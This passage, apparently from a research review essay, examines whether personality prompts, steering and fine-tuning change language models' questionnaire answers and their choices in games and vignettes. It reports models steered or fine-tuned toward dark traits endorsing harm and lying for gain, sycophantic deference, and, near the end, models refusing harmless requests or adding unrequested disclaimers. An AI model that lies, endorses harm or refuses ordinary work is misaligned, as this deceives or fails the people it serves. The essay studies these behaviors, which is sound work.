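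The card task has a similar weakness. Self-regulated people tend to take fewer risks, so the researchers expected the prompts to lower the number of cards. But the prompts describe a "goal-oriented" character, and the task's stated goal is to maximize points. In the invented example above, a model that becomes more disciplined about that goal should name more cards if it would otherwise name 3, and fewer if it would otherwise name 15. These changes could cancel out when averaged over models.

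The researchers used only two of the five tasks here, choosing those with the most counterintuitive results without personality prompts. They wanted to know whether an explicit prompt would make self-report and behavior agree where they had not before. The results don't show how often personality prompts fail in general, since the prompts might have changed behavior more in the other three tasks.

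Han, Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They defend the tasks as relevant to real uses of language models and say the tasks have established links with personality in people. They also note that the gap between self-reports and behavior persisted across three prompting methods, and they call for more behavioral tasks, developed with psychologists specifically for models. Their 2026 follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, adds that broad traits predict specific behaviors only weakly even in people.

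Another stated limitation is the absence of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This matters more now than it did in 2025, because leading models routinely reason. The tasks made reasoning even less likely by asking for only a number or a "yes" or "no". A model might need to reason to work out what a disciplined player would do with 32 cards, as a person might.

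### ActTraitBench

ActTraitBench, a benchmark from May 2026, uses tasks more closely linked to the traits. It gave people the tasks along with the BFI-2, which divides each of the Big Five into three facets, and revised the tasks over three rounds to strengthen the relation between people's choices and their self-reports on the matching facet. The final benchmark has valid tasks for 11 of the 15 facets and results from 94 people for comparison.

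The task for aesthetic sensitivity, a facet of openness, is about buying a cup for the office. The cup costs 99 points and works perfectly, but it is plain metal. The model gives the number of extra points, from 0 to 99, that it would pay for an artistic upgrade with no practical use, and explains its decision in two or three sentences. Another language model then scores the response for the trait.

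Judges' scores may be higher or lower than questionnaire scores, so the developers convert each judge score into a questionnaire score by its rank. If half of the judge's scores are below 4 and 80% are at 4 or below, a 4 becomes the average of the human questionnaire scores between the 50th and 80th percentiles. The gap for a trait is the self-reported score minus this converted behavioral score. There is also an overall gap, which for most models is close to the average of the squared gaps over the five traits. For GPT-4o, that average is 0.27, and the published overall gap is 0.283.

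Without a personality prompt, the overall gap between self-reports and behavior ranged from 0.189 to 2.170 among the 14 models, compared with 0.445 in people. GLM-5's self-reported neuroticism was 1.08, almost none, but its choices scored 3.39, which would fit a tendency to give flattering answers. A small gap isn't necessarily a good sign, because a model that always answers "neither agree nor disagree" will rarely be far from its behavior. The smallest gap belonged to Qwen3-1.7B, a tiny model whose self-reported scores were between 3.00 and 3.17 on every trait.

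The developers then used prompts to give each model a high and a low version of each trait, with target scores of 4 and 2, and measured how far self-reports and choices were from the target. They did this in separate sessions. In 12 of the 14 models, the choices were further from the target than the self-reports were. Across all 14, the average distance was 0.44 points for self-reports and 0.59 for choices.

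| Model | Distance, self-report | Distance, choices | Smallest possible high–low difference, self-report | Smallest possible high–low difference, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.121 | 0.545 | 1.76 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.189 | 0.561 | 1.62 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.537 | 1.37 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.477 | 0.494 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.655 | 0.659 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
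| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.941 | 0.918 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The count of 12 includes some near ties, such as DeepSeek-V3, whose two distances differ by 0.004. But in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the choices were about 4.5 times as far from the target as the self-reports, and in Gemini 3.1 Pro they were about three times as far.

The last two columns, calculated from the distances, show that the choices did move. If a model made the same choices with the high and low prompts and scored 3.2 both times, it would be 0.8 from the high target of 4 and 1.2 from the low target of 2, an average of 1.0. Any other unchanged score between 2 and 4 gives the same average, and scores outside that range give a higher one. An average distance below 1.0 therefore means that the two prompts led to different choices, with scores at least 2 − 2 × the average distance apart. All 14 models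 were below 1.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices differed by at least 0.93 of the 2 points asked for, and its self-reports by at least 1.37.

Some of the remaining distance may come from the scoring. If 30% of the responses to a task get the judge's top score, the conversion replaces that score with the average of the top 30% of human questionnaire scores. For a facet with a human mean of 2.9 and an SD of 0.7, this would be about 3.7. A model that made the most extraverted choice available would miss the target of 4 by 0.3 points. On the questionnaire, the same model could hit the target exactly by answering 4 to every direct item and 2 to every reversed one.

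The developers also caution that they kept revising the tasks until scores on them correlated with people's self-reports, so this selection may have produced some of the correlation. They recommend testing the final tasks on new participants. They also note that all the participants answered in Chinese and came from a fairly homogeneous group, and that the trait scores depend on the judge model, though it agreed well with human raters.

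### A proposed remedy

ActTraitBench includes a method for narrowing the gap, called the Chain of Cognitive Alignment. Before the model decides, it is prompted to identify its assigned personality, work out how the traits apply to the situation, and plan a response that fits them. The idea comes from research on self-awareness, including a 1976 experiment on how people behave in front of a mirror. The method reduced the overall gap in 12 of 13 models, from 1.130 to 0.892 on average (21%). In Qwen3-8B, the gap grew by about 25%.

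These results come from one run per model, and the starting gaps differed from those in the main test. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had a gap of 0.749 in the main test and 1.856 here before the remedy. The 13 models had an average gap of 0.82 in the main test without the remedy, which is lower than their average here with it. The improvement is therefore meaningful only relative to the paired run.

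A plain reminder of the persona worked nearly as well as the full procedure. When the developers compared the two on seven models, the full procedure reduced the gap by an average of 0.416 and the reminder by 0.330. Most of that difference came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, without which the averages would be 0.26 and 0.25. The full procedure was more dependable, since it helped in all seven models, while the reminder made DeepSeek-V3.2 worse. General instructions to reason step by step did not reduce the gap on average. Prompting the models to apply the persona to the decision seems to have helped more than extra reasoning. If so, the remedy makes a model follow its instruction more closely, which may be all a developer wants, but it isn't evidence of a disposition that operates by itself.

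Putting the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation narrowed the gap further, from 0.890 to 0.419 on average across seven models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 accounted for most of the reduction. The developers suggest that the questionnaire answers may have influenced the choices or revealed what the test was about, and they kept separate sessions for their main results.

### What the two studies add to each other

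Both studies found that personality prompts move self-reports more reliably than choices. Their agreement is stronger evidence because their methods are so different. Nobody selected the card game and the moral dilemmas for their correlation with the questionnaires used, so the weak effect on behavior could be due to the tasks. That explanation is less plausible for ActTraitBench, which includes only tasks related to the matching facet in people. ActTraitBench also covers newer models and at least one in its reasoning mode, Qwen3-235B. With personality prompts, that model's choices were closer to the targets than any other model's (a distance of 0.319), but still slightly further away than its self-reports (0.264). Both studies used prompts to induce traits, so they don't show whether the same is true of fine-tuning or steering.

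Han, Kocielnik and colleagues found almost no change in models' choices, while the ActTraitBench results imply a substantial change in most models. The difference is probably due to the tasks. Someone told to be open to experience can easily see what to do about an artistic cup, but being told to be disciplined gives little guidance on how many cards to turn over. However, when a task is obviously linked to the trait, a model can act on the wording of its prompt. If a model prompted to love art pays extra for the cup, its choice may echo the prompt as directly as its answer to a questionnaire item about art would.

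## Experiments in which behavior moved as well

Personality prompts had little effect on models' choices in *The Personality Illusion*, but in other experiments they changed choices a great deal. The models sometimes acted as people with the trait tend to act and sometimes did the opposite. Researchers gave the model a questionnaire after the induction in only some of these experiments, so it isn't always possible to compare the change in behavior with a change in self-report.

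### Cooperation and risk-taking

Sakai and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one Big Five score set to 1 or 5. In each round, both players got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 point if they defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got nothing. The opponents were simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. A fourth, tit-for-tat, started by cooperating and then copied the model's previous move. A fifth, grim trigger, cooperated until the model defected and then defected for the rest of the game.

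Agreeableness mattered far more than any other trait. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, even with the opponent that always cooperated. With agreeableness at 5, GPT-4o cooperated so often with the defecting and random opponents that it earned less than in any other personality condition. GPT-5 also cooperated more, but was harder to exploit.

This fits some of the research on people. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites an experiment by Kagel and McGee in which agreeableness strongly predicted cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It also cites one by Lönnqvist and colleagues in which high openness and low neuroticism predicted cooperation, but only when decisions had real payoffs. Neither openness nor neuroticism had much effect on the models.

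Sakai and colleagues ran no questionnaire check after the induction, but the scores from before it help to explain why most of the difference in cooperation came from the low agreeableness setting. Without a personality prompt, all three models scored about 4.25 on agreeableness, so the high setting of 5 was only about 0.75 points above their baseline, while the low setting of 1 was about 3.25 points below it.

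The prompt gave each trait's score and also described it in words, and this wording is a likely cause of the result. The description for an agreeableness score of 5 was "highly cooperative and trusting", and for a score of 1 it was "highly competitive and skeptical". The two moves in the game were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", so a model could choose between them just by matching their names to its description. The descriptions of the other four traits don't mention cooperation, which may be why those traits had so little effect.

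The payoffs also suggest that the models were following the wording. The low-agreeableness prompt told the model to put its own interests first, and the rules told it to get as many points as it could. These are the totals for ten rounds against tit-for-tat:

| Strategy | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 5 + 9 × 1 | 14 |
| Always cooperate | 10 × 3 | 30 |
| Cooperate nine times, then defect | 9 × 3 + 5 | 32 |

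GPT-5 often played the third strategy when it had no personality prompt. With agreeableness at 1, it played the first and gave up 18 points per game. Selfishness doesn't explain this well, because the switch lowered GPT-5's own score. Textbook game theory does recommend constant defection if both players are rational and know which round is the last, but GPT-5 could already play a higher-scoring strategy. The simplest explanation is that it connected "competitive" with "Defect". Renaming the moves "A" and "B" would have been an easy way to test this.

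In *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, Hedrih (2026) reports that the experiment later appeared in *Scientific Reports* and quotes the researchers as concluding that the models were not clearly exploitative even with altered personalities, possibly because of their safety training. This is hard to reconcile with the figures in the preprint. When a model never cooperates and its opponent always does, the model scores 50 points and the opponent scores none.

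Steering avoids putting the word "cooperative" in the model's input. According to Sakai and colleagues, higher agreeableness and conscientiousness made the steered Mistral model in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* more cooperative and easier to exploit. This is better evidence that the change doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, although the steering directions came from contrasting prompts about each trait.

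The link between trait and task is less obvious in an experiment on gambling by Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*. They prompted GPT-4o with the adjective lists from Serapio-García and colleagues and asked for the smallest sum it would accept instead of a gamble. For a 50% chance of $100, someone indifferent to risk would say $50. The researchers assumed that the subjective value of a gain *x* is *x*^α. If the model takes probabilities at face value, its answer for this gamble should be

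100 × 0.5^(1/α)

An α of 1 gives $50, and an α of 0.8 gives $42, a more cautious answer. A second parameter, λ, measures how much more heavily a loss weighs than an equal gain. A higher α or a lower λ therefore means more willingness to gamble. The table shows how each parameter correlates with the prompted level of the trait, and what the researchers report about people.

| Trait | Correlation with α | Correlation with λ | People high in the trait |
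|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.63 | −0.55 | take more risks for gains |
| Extraversion | 0.28 | −0.46 | take more risks |
| Neuroticism | 0.01 | 0.37 | take fewer risks |
| Conscientiousness | −0.25 | −0.30 | mostly take fewer risks |
| Agreeableness | 0.04 | −0.68 | take fewer risks |

All the correlations with λ are significant, but only openness and extraversion correlate significantly with α. Hartley and colleagues emphasize openness, which has the strongest correlation with α and matches the human pattern. More open versions of GPT-4o were also more averse to losses, as open people are in one of the studies they cite. But the strongest correlation in the table, between agreeableness and λ, runs opposite to the human pattern. More agreeable versions were less averse to losses, although agreeable people tend to avoid risk. Conscientiousness shows the same mismatch to a lesser degree.

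The prompts also produced a limited range of risk preferences. GPT-4o was nearly indifferent to risk without a personality prompt. No level of any trait made it truly risk-seeking about gains, and changing the level of openness only changed how cautious it was.

Hartley and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO to GPT-4o without a personality prompt, but they report no scores for the prompted versions. They rely on Serapio-García and colleagues for evidence that the prompts work. Hartley and colleagues' own results for an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, show why that is risky. Its α fell overall as prompted openness rose, whereas GPT-4o's α rose. Within the low levels, and again within the high levels, GPT-4-Turbo's α mostly rose as it should, but it dropped between the two groups, where the adjectives change from words like "socially conservative" to their opposites. The model apparently responded sensibly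 to the qualifiers "a bit" and "extremely" but didn't treat the two sets of adjectives as ends of one scale. A questionnaire might have shown whether its self-reported openness also dropped at that point.

In the published version, Hartley and colleagues extended the comparison to several models and found that most were indifferent to risk without a personality prompt.

In *Predictive Validity of LLM Personality Reports*, Huang and Hadfi tested more directly whether questionnaire scores predict behavior, using choices in two-player economic games. They compared the models' self-reports with observer reports, which are ratings by someone other than the model. Self-reports predicted play better in high-conflict games, while observer reports did better in games that depended on coordination. A questionnaire score may therefore predict play in one game much better than in another.

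### Behavior that moved against the human pattern

Zakazov and colleagues checked the models with a personality questionnaire, and every model passed. They then compared the models' behavior with human results from two classic experiments.

The first was the Ultimatum Game, in which the model could accept or refuse a share of $10. According to a 2007 dissertation by Pranjal Mehta, agreeable people and open people are more likely to accept an unfair offer. More agreeable models also accepted more offers, but higher openness led to more refusals in every model tested. The researchers repeated the game with GPT-4o-mini under five wordings of the prompt and got the same result for openness each time.

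Even where the overall direction was right, the effect rose steadily only in the obsolete GPT-4. In GPT-4o-mini, for instance, acceptance did not increase consistently between levels 5 and 7 of agreeableness. A researcher who compared only the lowest and highest levels would miss this unevenness.

The second experiment was based on Stanley Milgram's research on obedience. Milgram's participants played a teacher, and an experimenter told them to give a learner a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. At 315 volts, the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, but many participants continued. Bègue and colleagues (2015) found that agreeable and conscientious people gave stronger shocks in a version of this experiment.

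In the version for models, the model continued a story about a character called "The Teacher". The introduction described the Teacher's personality with the usual adjectives. After each passage, the model judged whether the Teacher had stopped or hesitated. The experimenter in the story urged a hesitant Teacher to go on, and the experiment ended if the urging failed more than five times at one level. The table shows the average level at which the Teacher withdrew, over 50 runs per condition.

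| Model | No personality | Least agreeable | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 33.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6 | 27.1 | 15.4 |

In all three models, the most agreeable teachers stopped first and the least agreeable went furthest, the opposite of what Bègue and colleagues found in people. All of GPT-4o's most agreeable teachers withdrew before the learner started pounding on the wall. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with a reworded introduction and 20 runs per condition, with averages of 26.8, 35.3 and 7.1.

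Zakazov and colleagues conclude that the models failed to behave in line with their personalities. I think the prompts induced something other than what the human studies measured. A failed induction would have left behavior unchanged or changed it erratically, but these prompts had a large effect in the same direction in three models. The most agreeable teachers in the stories also apologized to learners and worried about how they were doing. Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the models treated agreeableness as a measure of how "good" or "evil" the Teacher was.

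That is a sensible way to read the prompt. Milgram's experiment forces the teacher to choose between two people, because obliging the experimenter means hurting the learner. The adjectives for high agreeableness include both "cooperative" and "kind" and don't settle which should take priority. Someone who knew only that a teacher was extremely kind would probably expect that teacher to stop early. The agreeable people in the human study may have continued because they found it hard to defy the experimenter to his face. A model writing a story doesn't face that pressure from a character in it. The people in the study were also ordinary people who scored fairly high on agreeableness, not people whom anyone would describe as extremely kind.

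The result is reassuring if the researcher wants a kind assistant, but if the aim is to simulate how agreeable people respond to authority, the mismatch is a failure that the questionnaire didn't reveal. An agreeableness score combines answers about compassion with answers about getting along with others, so it can't show which tendency would prevail when the two conflict. A researcher could test this by writing one prompt with only the compassionate adjectives and another with only the compliant ones. If the Teacher continued for longer under the second prompt, the models would be more like people than they appear.

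The reversed effect of openness in the Ultimatum Game is harder to defend. Perhaps "socially progressive" and similar adjectives steer a model toward fairness, which is a reason to refuse an offer of $2 out of $10. But nobody has tested this, and the human evidence on openness in this game comes mainly from one dissertation.

The conscientiousness prompts had no significant effect on when the Teacher withdrew, compared with no personality. This comparison may miss a difference between the two extremes in Llama-3.3-70B, where the least conscientious Teachers withdrew at level 19.1 on average and the most conscientious at 25.3. The difference is in the same direction as in humans, and a *t*-test on the published averages and spreads gives a *p* of about 0.03. But with three models to choose from, one such result could easily be due to chance.

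Developers' training choices also affect behavior. A version of GPT-4o released three months after the first was less willing to give shocks overall and much more sensitive to the prompt for the highest agreeableness. A questionnaire check on one version of a model therefore can't be relied on for the next.

### Dark traits that changed some choices

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Cameron Berg and Roshni Lulla steered Llama-3.3-70B towards the Dark Triad using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features that each ideally correspond to one concept. To choose features, they had the model respond to 140 questionnaire items as a manipulative character and again as a kind one, then took the features that differed most, such as one labeled "manipulation and control". They also chose a second set by searching the feature labels for keywords such as "Machiavellian"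 and "narcissistic". The two sets had no features in common. In a separate condition, they used a prompt that described the model as deeply Machiavellian, with no steering.

The researchers measured self-report with the SD3 and behavior with twelve vignettes, such as one in which the model could exploit a colleague's mistake. Both scores run from 1 to 5. The researchers also used moral dilemmas, some in which harming someone achieves little and others in which it serves a greater good.

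| Condition | SD3 | Vignettes | Endorsed harm for little benefit | Endorsed harm for a greater good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Features found by contrast | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
| Features found by keyword | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% | 50% |

Berg and Lulla's main conclusion is that the features found by contrast changed both self-report and behavior, while those found by keyword changed only self-report. Taken alone, the SD3 and vignette results fit this conclusion, but the keyword features also more than doubled the endorsement of harm in both kinds of dilemma. In the dilemmas where harm serves a greater good, they had a larger effect than the features found by contrast.

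However, the dilemmas may not measure dark traits well. When the researchers reversed the contrast features to make the model kinder, its endorsement of harm still rose, to 40% and 36%. Steering in almost any direction may have disturbed the model's answers. The scoring could also exaggerate small changes. The model rated each harmful action from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as endorsement, so a move from 3 to 4 counted as a new endorsement.

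The vignettes are also a weak test of behavior, because the model rated them on a five-point scale, under an instruction that introduced the task as a personality questionnaire. The high vignette scores therefore show that the effect extended from ratings of general statements to ratings of specific situations, but not that the model would exploit a colleague if it were working with one.

The design also favored the features found by contrast. The researchers chose the number of features and the steering strength by trying several settings on the SD3 and the vignettes, the same measures they then reported. They used the chosen strength for the keyword features without testing other strengths on them, so the keyword features might have changed the vignette ratings at a different strength.

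Cohen's *d* for the vignettes is very large (10.62 with the contrast features and 106.89 with the prompt) because each condition had only five trials, which were almost identical. With the contrast features, ratings rose by an average of 0.77 points, or about nine points in total across twelve ratings.

The paper's title comes from a deception task in which the model knows the payoffs of two options and sends a message about them to someone who doesn't. The model made the same choices in every condition, including with the Machiavellian prompt. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may have protected honesty in particular, but an appendix supports a simpler explanation, that the model was ignoring the payoffs. When they swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model still recommended the same option, and in some cases it explained that this option was better for itself when its own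 payoff was equal either way. If the model ignores the payoffs, the task can't detect a change in its willingness to lie for gain.

The vignettes are also evidence against the idea that the model's honesty is protected in general. Two of the twelve are about deception, and their scores stayed at 1 under steering. With the Machiavellian prompt, the twelve vignettes averaged 4.83, for a total of 58 points. The other ten can contribute at most 50, so the two about deception must have scored at least 8 out of 10 between them. The prompted model endorsed deceiving people when it rated the vignettes, but its messages in the deception task didn't change.

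Lulla and colleagues used a similar deception task and did find a change. They gave the SD3, moral dilemmas and the deception task five times to each of their fine-tuned models, which included versions of Llama-3.3-70B. In the dilemmas and the deception task, the models chose between two options, which is closer to behavior than giving a rating.

The SD3 scores confirmed that the models had become darker, but not that each had acquired the intended trait. Models trained on Machiavellian answers scored 4.22 on Machiavellianism, compared with 2.73 before training, but their scores also rose from 2.16 to 3.86 on psychopathy and from 2.65 to 3.60 on narcissism. The models trained to be narcissistic or psychopathic scored higher on Machiavellianism than on the trait they had been trained for. The questionnaire therefore gives no reason to attribute a ruthless choice by one of these models to the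 trait it was trained for rather than to Machiavellianism.

| Measure | Before training | All three dark traits | Machiavellian | Narcissistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed harm for little benefit | 22.3% | 44.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% |
| Endorsed harm for a greater good | 49.6% | 71.9% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Lies for gain, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.44 | 1.43 | 1.62 |
| Honest messages that help the other player, out of 3 | 2.41 | 2.31 | 2.23 | 1.81 |

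Fine-tuning on a few dozen questionnaire answers thus affected choices that didn't involve rating oneself. Such narrow training could have damaged the models and made their choices more random, which may have contributed to the changes in three of the four measures but can't explain the fourth. A model that chose at random would endorse harm half the time, lie 1.5 times out of 3 and be honest 1.5 times out of 3. Three measures moved towards those values, but endorsement of harm for a greater good started at 50% and rose to about 70%.

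Lulla and colleagues also tested 318 people, and they argue that the models' choices resemble those of people with dark traits. Among the behavioral tasks, endorsing harm for a greater good was the best predictor of Machiavellianism in people, and lying was associated with narcissism. The narcissistic models also told the most lies. This match is weak evidence, since the analysis of narcissism in people failed to predict the scores of participants it hadn't been fitted to. The analysis for Machiavellianism did better and explained about a quarter of the variation.

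### How much is due to harsh adjectives

The usual prompt for low agreeableness describes the model as unkind, selfish, cold and harsh. These words describe a trait, but they are also insults, and a model might respond to the hostility as much as to the trait. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) compared this prompt with a politer description of a disagreeable person, who is "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" and prefers efficiency to diplomacy.

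They tested both prompts on teams of AI agents that wrote code, developed research ideas or bargained over the price of a product. They rely on Serapio-García and colleagues for evidence that the harsh prompt induces low agreeableness. To examine the effect on the agents' conversations, they had GPT-4o-mini label each part of a message as a question, a disagreement, a suggestion or an acknowledgment.

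With the harsh prompt, disagreement rose from almost none to about half of what agents based on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Grok-3 wrote to each other while coding. The effect on their results depended on the task. In coding, only Grok-3 completed significantly fewer milestones, the intermediate goals by which the benchmark measures progress. Keluskar and colleagues suggest this is because code has to meet formal requirements however rudely the agents talk to each other. In research, three of the four models completed far fewer milestones. In bargaining, buyers and sellers almost never reached a deal.

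The polite prompt reduced these effects by very different amounts. The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows the drop with the polite prompt as a share of the drop with the harsh one.

| Task and model | No personality | Harsh prompt | Polite prompt | Share of the drop that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research milestones, GPT-4o | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 | 23% |
| Research milestones, Grok-3 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 | 89% |
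| Research milestones, DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 93% |
| Deals reached, GPT-4o | 37% | 1% | 16% | 58% |
| Deals reached, DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 0% | 7% | 61% |
| Deals reached, Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 10% | 68% |

Harsh wording seems to have caused most of the damage to GPT-4o's research, but it hardly mattered for Grok-3 and DeepSeek. An experiment that used only GPT-4o and the harsh adjectives would have greatly overestimated how much a disagreeable personality harms research.

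The conversations changed even more with the wording. Under the polite prompt, the agents almost never disagreed openly. In coding, Grok-3's mix of messages was almost the same as without a personality, but its average milestones still fell from 14.2 to 11.9. The harsh prompt had lowered them to 10.9. If the smaller drop is real, a hostile tone can't fully explain the worse results.

Some of the drop in deals may come from the meaning of the harsh prompt's words, regardless of tone, because the prompt includes "very uncooperative" and a deal requires one agent to accept the other's offer. To test whether the disagreeable agents were just refusing to agree, Keluskar and colleagues told another set of agents to keep making proposals but never accept one. With GPT-4o, the disagreeable agents changed their opening offer in 90% of negotiations, close to the 95% for agents without a personality,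 while the agents told never to accept did so in only 63%. With DeepSeek the order was reversed, at 47% for the disagreeable agents and 87% for those told never to accept. A disagreeable prompt evidently works differently from an order not to accept, and its effect varies by model.

The polite prompt has the same problem as the harsh one, since an agent that is "skeptical of consensus" also has a reason not to close a deal. It is probably also weaker, because it has no "very" in front of each adjective and being candid is a milder form of disagreeableness than being selfish. The smaller effects could mean that the insults had inflated the original results, or that the polite prompt induced less of the trait. A questionnaire could have helped distinguish these explanations. If both prompts lowered agreeableness scores by the same amount, the harsh tone would better explain the difference,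 but if the polite prompt lowered them by only half as much, smaller effects on the tasks would be expected.

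## Why self-reports and choices come apart

Inductions nearly always change self-reports, but they change choices only in some tasks. One possible reason is that the questionnaires ask about broad traits, which predict single choices poorly even in people. Another is that a model's choices depend heavily on what else is in the conversation. A third is that self-reports and choices have different causes inside the model, so an induction can change one without changing the other. All three could be true at once, but they predict different results, and three studies from 2026 help to distinguish them.

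### Broad traits and single choices

In people, a broad trait rarely correlates above .20 with a specific behavior. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* cites Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* for this benchmark. At .20, the trait accounts for 4% of the variation in the behavior (0.20² = 0.04). For example, extraverts talk more than introverts over a year, but knowing who is extraverted helps little in predicting who will speak first at a particular meeting.

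Suppose a trait correlates at .20 with the number of cards people turn over in a game, and a prompt raises the trait by two standard deviations (SDs). If the whole correlation comes from the trait's effect on the behavior, then

change in behavior = 0.20 × 2 = 0.4 SDs

If people turn over 12 cards on average, with an SD of 6, this is a change of 2.4 cards. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher who compares a prompted group with an unprompted one needs

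participants per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.4² = 98

or about 200 in total. A prompt that raised the trait by only one SD would require four times as many.

The calculation assumes that the trait itself, not just the questionnaire score, rises by two standard deviations, and that behavior changes linearly with the trait. It also assumes that each choice comes from a different participant, which is false for repeated runs of one model. Finally, it assumes that choices within each group vary as much as they do among people, which is probably false for repeated runs too.

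By this standard, some weak effects on behavior are unsurprising. The largest coefficient for sycophancy in *The Personality Illusion*, 0.32, isn't far below the 0.4 in the example. But many inductions move self-reports by much more than two SDs. Eder and colleagues' two prompts produced extraversion scores roughly 4.7 human SDs apart. If the trait had moved that far, the same arithmetic would predict a difference in behavior of 0.94 SDs, which 18 participants per group would be enough to detect. The relationship may not stay linear at such extremes, but a broad trait that really moved this far should have some visible effect on behavior.

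### Asking about the task itself

A narrower questionnaire should predict behavior better. According to the psychologist Icek Ajzen's Theory of Planned Behavior, people's behavior follows most directly from their intentions. These depend on whether they think the behavior is a good idea (attitude), whether they feel that others expect it (subjective norm) and whether they believe they can do it (perceived control). Questionnaires based on the theory name a particular action in a particular setting. One item might ask whether respondents intend to play cautiously in the next 20 rounds of a card game, whereas the BFI asks whether they "worry a lot". In people, intentions correlate with behavior at about .47.

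*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* gave 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, both kinds of questionnaire and four tasks from *The Personality Illusion*. Two of the tasks were the card game and the moral dilemmas. In the third, which tested honesty, the model rated its confidence in its answers to factual questions and then rated it again on review. The fourth was a text version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how far a model's word associations follow stereotypes.

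For each task, the intention questionnaire asked about one of two strategies, and the behavior score measured how well the model's choices fitted that strategy. The researchers induced no personality at this stage and varied only the randomness of the replies, the random seed and a neutral system prompt. This gave 27 settings, each run with both strategies, for a total of 54 runs per model and task. In each run, the model answered the questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation.

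| Task | The two strategies | Best correlation, intention questionnaire | Best correlation, Big Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas (sycophancy) | judge independently; defer when uncertain | .47 | .06 |
| Confidence ratings (honesty) | match confidence to the evidence; keep it stable | .67 | .07 |
| Card game (risk-taking) | avoid losses; seek gains | .22 | .06 |
| Word associations (implicit bias) | sort without bias; sort fast and by intuition | −.59 | −.03 |

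A positive correlation means that behavior went in the direction the researchers predicted from the questionnaire. Without the implicit-bias task, the intention questionnaire correlated with behavior at .40 on average, close to the correlation for people. Models varied widely, and over all four tasks the correlation was .75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the 88 correlations with Big Five traits, only three were significant, and two of those were opposite to the prediction.

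Both halves of this comparison have a weakness, so it supports the idea that the Big Five is too broad less strongly than it seems to. The 54 runs behind each correlation combine two differently worded questionnaires. Suppose that in 27 runs a model rates its intention to judge independently at 6, and its choices fit that strategy perfectly. In the other 27, it rates its intention to defer at 4, and its choices fit deferring 43% of the time. The correlation over all 54 runs is 1, even though the ratings predict nothing among runs with the same wording. An appendix shows that the correlations for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias came largely from this kind of difference between the two wordings.

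To remove the step, the researchers compared the same setting under both wordings and tested whether a larger change in self-report went with a larger change in behavior. The correlation rose to .46 for the card game but disappeared for sycophancy (−.02). The method doesn't suit the honesty task, because that task's two strategies aren't opposites. The card game is therefore the best evidence that intention items predict how a model will act. In the dilemmas, the wording of the questionnaire seems to have changed the ratings and the choices together.

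The negative correlation for implicit bias probably has a similar cause. The models' associations were strongly stereotyped whichever strategy the questionnaire described. If the models endorsed sorting without bias more than sorting by intuition, their behavior was a worse match for the strategy they rated higher. The researchers compare this with people who try hard to suppress a bias and show it anyway.

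Big Five scores were unlikely to predict behavior in this design, because there is no reason to expect that changing the random seed or a neutral system prompt would make a model more open or more anxious. When the researchers repeated the BFI with the same settings in another session, the two sets of trait scores correlated at only .01 to .10, so the differences between runs were nearly all noise, which can't predict behavior. Items can agree with one another within a run even if the total changes at random between runs, so the item agreement the researchers cite isn't enough to show that the BFI was reliable.

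In a later condition, the models answered as 30 different characters. Openness scores then varied more and were much more repeatable, and they correlated with risk-taking in the card game at .21, about as high as such correlations get in people. The best Big Five correlations in the other three tasks stayed between −.08 and .09. This one result out of four is limited evidence that Big Five scores can sometimes predict a model's choices. The original estimates don't rule that out. For the dilemmas, the honesty task and the card game, the upper ends of the confidence intervals were between .18 and .21, so they are compatible with the weak correlations found in people.

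### A questionnaire written for language models

Human inventories may also fail because they ask about the wrong things. Models differ in how often they refuse harmless requests or add disclaimers that nobody asked for, and no human questionnaire covers this. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about such behaviors and gave each of them 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. Each item had its own conversation. The answers formed five groups:

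- Responsiveness: adapts to the user and engages with the request.
- Deference: stays within what the user asked and withholds judgment.
- Guardedness: is cautious and refuses ambiguous requests.
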